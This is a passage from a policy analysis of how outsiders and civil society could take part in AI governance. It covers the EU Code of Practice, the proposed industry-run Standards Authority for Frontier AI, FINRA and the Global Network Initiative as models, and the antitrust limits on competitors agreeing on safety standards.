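The Code requires each signatory covered by the safety chapter to have a safety framework and to show it unredacted to the AI Office. In the framework, the signatory must state "whether and, if so, by what process" input from governments and other outsiders affects its decisions to develop or release a model. A signatory can therefore answer that outsiders have no influence, as the words "if at all" also allow in the Seoul commitments.

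Other provisions give people without technical training slightly more opportunity to take part. Signatories recognise the value of involving "expert or lay representatives of civil society" in understanding a model's effects. The Code lists community consultations and interviews with lay people as possible ways to gather information about a risk, and regular talks with affected groups as a possible way to monitor a model after release. A company can choose other listed methods instead, such as web searches and literature reviews.

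The Code lets a developer assign oversight of its risk management to a committee of directors or to an independent body such as a council. A more ambitious company could therefore set up something like Meta's Oversight Board and give it access to the company's risk assessments, but the Code does not require this.

The Code seems to have had little effect so far, since OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* still says only that the company "may" seek input from outside experts. OpenAI and Anthropic later let in embedded evaluators, but they promised this only after the Hugging Face attack, so the Code probably contributed little to the decision.

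A before-and-after comparison would give a firmer answer. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025), released just as the Code was published, compares companies' existing policies with each safety measure in the third draft. Researchers could repeat the comparison with the frameworks published since, and look for promises that only signatories have strengthened.

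### The standards that will follow

The Code is an interim measure until European standards bodies produce technical standards for AI. Civil society may find it even harder to take part in that work than in drafting the Code, whose chairs had a public duty to consider everyone's comments. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) describes the standards bodies as private organisations historically dominated by industry and reports that civil society has 9% of the seats on the European committee for AI standards.

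On 16 November 2026 the European Group on Ethics, which advises the Commission, and the EU's Chief Scientific Advisors issued a joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. They urged the EU to enforce the AI Act without weakening it and to build its own capacity to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies that make them. They also called for continuous monitoring, incident reporting and learning from near misses.

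Public evaluators would solve one problem that the Code leaves open, which is that a developer can choose every outsider who tests its model. The statement's summary recommends more scientific and technical expertise but does not mention seats for civil society. A public laboratory could measure whether a model discriminates against job applicants, but someone would still have to decide that this was worth testing.

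## Industry bodies with seats for outsiders

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a joint body to set safety standards for the most capable AI models. They hoped to open it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 and expected to run it without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They have not announced any seats for the public or for civil society organisations. Some older industry bodies have them. People from outside the industry hold most of the seats on the board of the American stockbrokers' self-regulator, and human rights groups in the Global Network Initiative vote on whether internet companies have kept their commitments.

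### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* lists four planned tasks: supporting outside organisations that test models before release, writing guidelines for reporting safety incidents, defining what the companies' voluntary commitments mean in practice, and setting qualifications for independent auditors. The working group had not agreed whether SAFA should also test models itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some members of the group think it has too few resources. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, noted that the plan did not yet include enforcement powers.

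The idea developed from a July 2026 proposal by Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he suggested a standards body overseen by the federal government and modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. Leading AI companies would provide most of the money and, at first, volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before being offered in the United States, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*. Start-ups and universities with less capable models would be exempt.

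The other two companies' leaders wanted something different. Dario Amodei of Anthropic favoured a federal agency with the power to block releases from the agency's first day, while Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed a US-led international forum that would certify companies and countries. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares the three plans. SAFA, as reported in September, would involve the government less than any of these plans.

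The administration had considered going further. In July, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a similar body under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees FINRA. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article by 李 on a Chinese financial news site, cites The Information as reporting that a draft executive order later stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia publicly opposed the plan. By the same account, the White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to find a consensus within the industry before it would get involved.

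Zuckerberg also reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Meta holds that each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Meta also has a practical reason to object, because it could face rules that three competitors had written without it. SAFA's founders did not expect to evaluate Meta's models in the first round, but would apply the standards to Meta once its models were capable enough.

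Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, made that complaint more bluntly. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), he accused the large American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety and said the dispute was over who writes the rules and whose interests they protect.

No launch had become public by early December 2026. On 3 December, the signatories of the White House Accord, including Meta and Nvidia, met administration officials and agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also promised to hire an external auditor by the end of December, according to a White House statement quoted in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). If they meet that deadline, they will probably choose their auditors before SAFA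 decides what qualifications an auditor needs.

### Whom the founders have considered

For chief executive, the working group considered Sriram Krishnan, a former venture capitalist who advised the Trump administration on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. Its shortlist for chair reportedly included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and the investor David Friedberg. ETV Bharat reports that the companies had approached Krishnan and Prabhakar. 李 cautions that they had not contacted everyone on the list.

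The possible scientific advisers were Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, a former Anthropic trustee who has since joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. Both know the subject well but would have conflicts of interest. Barnes would advise a body that sets the qualifications for evaluators such as METR, and Christiano helps govern the foundation that controls OpenAI, one of the companies SAFA would assess.

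Most of these people count as outsiders because they don't work for the three companies and, as far as anyone has reported, don't invest in them. But nobody on the list would represent users, workers or any other section of the public. Hassabis's proposal had the same gap. It reserved board seats for independent technical experts and for the open-source community, meaning developers who let anyone download and modify their software. Those seats would help Cohere's side of the argument more than they would help members of the public, such as patients or parents.

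The founders have not settled who can join, so they could still add public seats. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy argue that the founders should reserve places for public interest organisations and allied governments from the start. They expect the public to distrust a body that measures only what companies and security agencies fear and ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. They also propose that non-industry donors pay for writing the standards and AI companies pay for shared testing equipment. Organisations such as the RAND research institute and the Center for Democracy & Technology would run the evaluations together.

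Hassabis has since expressed some sympathy for wider participation. In December he backed a set of AI principles that King Charles launched at Buckingham Palace, saying they dealt with questions that "cannot be left to technologists alone", according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). He gave up his executive role in August and is now Google DeepMind's chair.

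### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private non-profit organisation that writes rules for brokerage firms, licenses the people who work for them, monitors the markets for manipulation and punishes misconduct. It is funded by its members' fees (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026).

FINRA's bylaws require public governors to outnumber industry governors. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors: three from small firms, one from a medium-sized firm and three from large ones. The board appoints the public governors, who cannot have significant business ties to brokers. They usually have experience in finance, law, government or universities, so they are closer to Britain's professional lay members than to a panel chosen by lot.

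FINRA's public governors help set policy but do not normally hear disciplinary cases. When FINRA's staff accuse a broker of misconduct, a hearing officer employed by FINRA decides the case with two panellists who usually come from the industry. The broker can appeal to a council on which non-industry members have a majority, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

FINRA's authority depends on the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which Congress amended in 1938 to allow for this kind of body. The law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join FINRA, and the SEC must approve most changes to FINRA's rules after giving the public a chance to comment. The SEC can also change those rules itself. An AI standards body that companies founded by agreement would lack most of this support:

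| FINRA's power | What it depends on | What a private AI body could do |
|---|---|---|
| Making firms join | Statute | Invite companies to join |
| Writing rules for the whole industry | Statute and SEC approval | Bind only companies that agree |
| Demanding records | Its rules, backed by the threat of a ban | Demand them under a contract |
| Ending a firm's business by expelling it | Statute | Take away membership and publish the reason |
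| Fining members | Its rules, backed by the threat of expulsion | Collect fines a company has agreed to pay |
| Giving outsiders a board majority | Its own bylaws | The same |

The last row is the easiest for SAFA to copy. The 1934 Act requires only that at least one director represent investors and companies that issue securities. FINRA went beyond that minimum, and three AI companies could do the same without waiting for Congress.

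FINRA's other penalties, such as fines, depend heavily on the threat of expulsion. In 2011 a federal appeals court held that FINRA could not sue a former member to collect an unpaid fine, but brokers still have to pay if they want to stay in the industry. By contrast, an AI developer expelled from SAFA could keep selling its models.

Critics still consider FINRA too lenient, even though public members hold a majority on its board. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) cites Senator Elizabeth Warren's complaint that it favours the firms that fund it over investors, and a former head of enforcement who thinks its fines are too low to change the behaviour of large brokerages. SLCG, a consulting firm, found that FINRA had not applied its new "restricted" label to any firm in the first year, although SLCG identified at least 13 that seemed to deserve it. SLCG isn't neutral, because it advises law firms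 that sue brokers, but it relied on public records that others can check.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest one explanation, which they call "composition drift". Public members' interests shift over time, as on some American licensing boards, and the board's attention moves away from the public. Reserving seats for public members can't prevent this by itself, but limiting their later employment in the industry would help.

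### Constitutional challenges to FINRA

Brokers have recently argued that FINRA has too much government power for a private organisation. The most important case began when FINRA tried to expel Alpine Securities, a Utah firm, through an accelerated procedure. Alpine argued that the Constitution does not let Congress give such a decision to private people without enough government control, and that FINRA's hearing officers should be appointed the same way as federal officials.

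In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington accepted part of the first argument. It held that FINRA probably could not expel Alpine before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because expulsion could destroy the firm before any public official had looked at the case. The court let FINRA's hearing continue and did not decide whether FINRA's structure as a whole was unconstitutional. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025.

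That same month, the Supreme Court ruled in a case about telephone subsidies that a private company could help administer a federal programme as long as the agency kept the final say. Together, the two decisions suggest that Congress could probably let SAFA test AI models and recommend action. But if SAFA could block a release by itself, a developer would have a good argument that a government agency must review the decision first.

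This affects the mandatory stage of Hassabis's plan. If SAFA failed a model and its developer disagreed, an agency would need people who understood the test results and enough time to review the decision before signing it. Kahn reports that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wanted independent audits and a clear plan for moving from voluntary to mandatory testing. That plan would also have to specify which public official could overrule the standards body.

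### Human rights groups in the Global Network Initiative

The Global Network Initiative gives civil society a larger part in judging companies. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo launched it in 2008 with human rights groups, academics and investors, after American internet companies were criticized for helping the Chinese government censor the web and identify dissidents. Its principles cover how a company should respond when a government demands user data or asks it to remove content.

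The board has an independent chair. Companies hold about half of the other seats, and civil society organisations, academics and investors share the rest. Each group chooses its own representatives, so Google cannot select the human rights groups that assess it.

An assessment works like this:

1. The Initiative's board approves a list of assessors, who must show that they are competent and independent.
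2. The company picks an assessor from the list and pays for the work.
3. The assessor reviews the company's policies and then a set of real cases, such as a government's demand for a user's emails. Members from outside the companies can suggest subjects for these cases.
4. The assessor interviews staff and reads internal records, though the company may withhold legally privileged material, trade secrets and anything the law forbids it to reveal.
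5. The board receives a confidential report and questions both the assessor and the company.
6. The board votes on whether the company is making good-faith efforts to apply the principles, with improvement over time.
7. The Initiative publishes a summary of the findings.

In January 2014, the board announced that Google, Microsoft and Yahoo had passed the first full round of assessments. The standard is lenient, since a company can show good faith despite serious mistakes. But people who campaign against the company's conduct can read non-public evidence, question executives about it and vote on the result. No campaigner has a comparable role on Anthropic's trust.

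The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group that had belonged to the Initiative since its launch, resigned in October 2013. Four months earlier, Edward Snowden had leaked documents on mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Secrecy laws prevented companies from telling other members or the assessors about much of what the government had ordered them to do. The EFF said it could no longer take part without knowing what compromises the companies had been forced to make. It also doubted that even an independent audit could uncover weaknesses that a government had secretly introduced.

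The EFF acknowledged that many people in the companies also disliked the surveillance, and it did not accuse the Initiative of choosing bad assessors. The Initiative admitted in its 2014 report that assessors could not examine secret national security requests. Longer assessments or stricter standards would not have solved the problem, because only the government could lift the secrecy.

AI developers may create a similar blind spot. Nguyen and colleagues expect tests of frontier models to produce findings that governments want to classify. A civil society member who was not allowed to see the most important test results might then vote on whether a company had managed a cyber risk. They propose deciding in advance what goes into public ratings, what only the developer can see and what the government may classify. Outside members should also be able to state publicly that they had too little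 information to reach a view, so that a company could not present a vote on partial evidence as a clean result.

SAFA could use most of the seven steps for companies' safety frameworks. An assessor might choose three release decisions and, for each one, check whether the company ran the tests it had promised, who saw the results and why it went ahead. A consumer group could suggest one of the three decisions.

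### The Partnership on AI and the Frontier Model Forum

The Partnership on AI already brings AI companies and civil society together, but it does not judge its members in this way. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded it in 2016 with a plan to split the board equally between corporate and non-corporate members. It does research, holds meetings and writes recommendations that members are free to adopt.

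Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020. It wrote that civil society's role in the Partnership was shrinking, and that Access Now had not seen the Partnership change companies' attitudes or persuade them to consult civil society regularly. The two also disagreed about face recognition. Access Now wanted a ban on uses that enable mass surveillance, while the Partnership had published material explaining how the technology works and encouraging further discussion.

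Equal seats on the Partnership on AI's board gave civil society groups some control over what it published, but not over what companies sold. A body that needs members as different as Amazon and Access Now to agree can explain face recognition more easily than it can call for a ban. Campaigners can still learn how a technology works and meet the people who build it, but a small organisation has to decide whether those meetings are worth its staff's time.

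In 2023, Partnership on AI's *The AI Community Must Align on Safety* introduced a policy committee to advise the Partnership, with members from Microsoft, Apple and IBM as well as the Center for Democracy & Technology, the human rights group WITNESS and the Argentine Asociación por los Derechos Civiles. The Partnership's more recent work includes guidance on releasing general-purpose models, labelling AI-generated media and detecting failures in AI agents. It also includes the comments on the EU code described earlier, but none of these activities includes a vote on whether a particular company has kept its promises.

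The Frontier Model Forum admits only companies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. Its members compare safety methods, fund research and, under a 2025 agreement, share information about weaknesses and threats. They have good reason to keep some of these discussions private, because a warning about how to bypass a model's safeguards would also help an attacker. When the founders announced the Forum, they promised an advisory board of people with varied backgrounds and said they would consult civil society on the Forum's design, but did not offer it a role in making decisions.

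According to 李, a person who had worked with the Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new institution, whether or not it solves the problem. SAFA would duplicate some of the Forum's work. To offer much more, it would need independent governors or the ability to certify auditors.

### When competitors agree on safety

SAFA's founders compete with one another, so any agreement between them carries legal risk. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade, and a business harmed by one can sue for three times its losses.

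Courts weigh the benefits of technical standards against the harm to competition, and usually accept them. Three companies could probably agree legally on how to test whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon. The legal risk increases if the test costs so much that only they can afford it, or if they persuade customers to boycott anyone who has not passed. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have the lawyers and security teams to handle complicated certification, as Axios points out, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder.

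An agreement to slow down carries more legal risk. Hassabis said his proposed body could coordinate a slowdown among leading developers if the situation became serious enough, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026). To an antitrust lawyer, that looks like competitors agreeing to offer less. In 1969 the Justice Department sued American carmakers, which it accused of agreeing to delay pollution-reducing equipment, and the companies settled. An AI slowdown would aim to protect the public, but that may not make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to let engineers justify a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings.

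Competitors run into an antitrust problem when they promise one another to pause. A company can still pause by itself, as OpenAI did in August, and competitors may jointly ask the government to order a pause, because antitrust law protects petitions to the government.

### The dentists' case

Public authority can remove some of this risk, but calling an organisation a regulator is not enough. The Supreme Court explained why in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), a case about a board the state had created to regulate dentistry. Six of the board's eight members were practising dentists elected by other dentists, one was a dental hygienist, and one was a consumer appointed by the governor.

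Dentists complained that beauty salons and shopping-centre kiosks were whitening teeth at lower prices. The board sent at least 47 letters ordering the providers and product manufacturers to stop, without going to court or asking any other state official to approve its interpretation of the law. The non-dentists left the market. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law, ruled that the board had unlawfully restricted competition.

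The board replied that it was a state agency, and states are generally exempt from the Sherman Act. The Supreme Court rejected this defence by six votes to three. A board controlled by people active in the profession it regulates is exempt only when it follows a clearly stated state policy and the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must not be active in the market itself, must be able to veto or change the board's decisions, and must actually examine their substance rather than just have the power to intervene.

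The Court ruled on when regulatory boards controlled by professionals can claim an exemption. It did not ban professionals from regulatory boards or hold that every board they control breaks the law. The three dissenting judges thought that a state agency should be exempt regardless of who sits on it, and warned that courts would struggle to decide how many professionals it takes to control a board.

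### What public members and supervision would change at SAFA

North Carolina's consumer member had one of eight votes and could not have stopped the letters. If outsiders had controlled the board, it might not have needed active supervision. Many states could therefore reduce their legal risk by giving public members a majority. Britain did this with its legal regulators, though for other reasons.

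The same change would do less for SAFA. It would be a private body, so it could not claim a state's exemption just because outsiders outnumbered its founders. Its companies would still be competitors who had agreed to follow common rules. A public majority could still help in practice by making it harder for the founders to write a standard that shut out Cohere, and by giving a court evidence that safety was the real purpose.

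Giving outsiders seats could also help an industry body qualify for protection under a 2004 law that limits the damages some standards organisations have to pay. To qualify, an organisation must be open, balance different interests, follow fair procedures, allow appeals and seek consensus. A board of only Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would have trouble showing balance. The law protects the organisation but not its members, and it does not cover agreements to restrict production.

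Open membership can let companies swing a vote by recruiting new members. In the 1980s, an association that wrote a widely used electrical code considered allowing plastic pipes for wiring. Makers of steel pipe recruited 230 people to join and vote against the change, and it failed by four votes. The Supreme Court refused to exempt the leading company in the scheme from antitrust law. SAFA would need to limit how many votes any company and its allies could hold, and to check who paid for the supposedly independent members.

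Government supervision gives stronger protection from antitrust liability if Congress authorises it, but that protection did not cover everything FINRA's predecessors did. In 1963 the Supreme Court held the New York Stock Exchange liable for having its members cut off two Texas dealers without explanation or a hearing, because the SEC had no power to review that decision. An AI body would similarly need a law that covered the specific activity it wanted to carry out.

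Supervision does not ensure that the rules are good. An agency could approve a weak standard because it lacked the staff to evaluate it, or because the president had promised not to slow the industry. Public members could object to the standard beforehand, and publish their reasons if the agency approved it anyway.

Suppose SAFA's public members persuaded the board to call for a three-month delay in training larger models. Each company could decide whether to follow the advice. If the companies made a binding agreement with one another to follow it, the public members' votes would not protect them from a lawsuit. They would be much safer if Congress had authorised such delays and an agency had reviewed the evidence and approved this one. Cohere could then put its case to the agency before the delay began.
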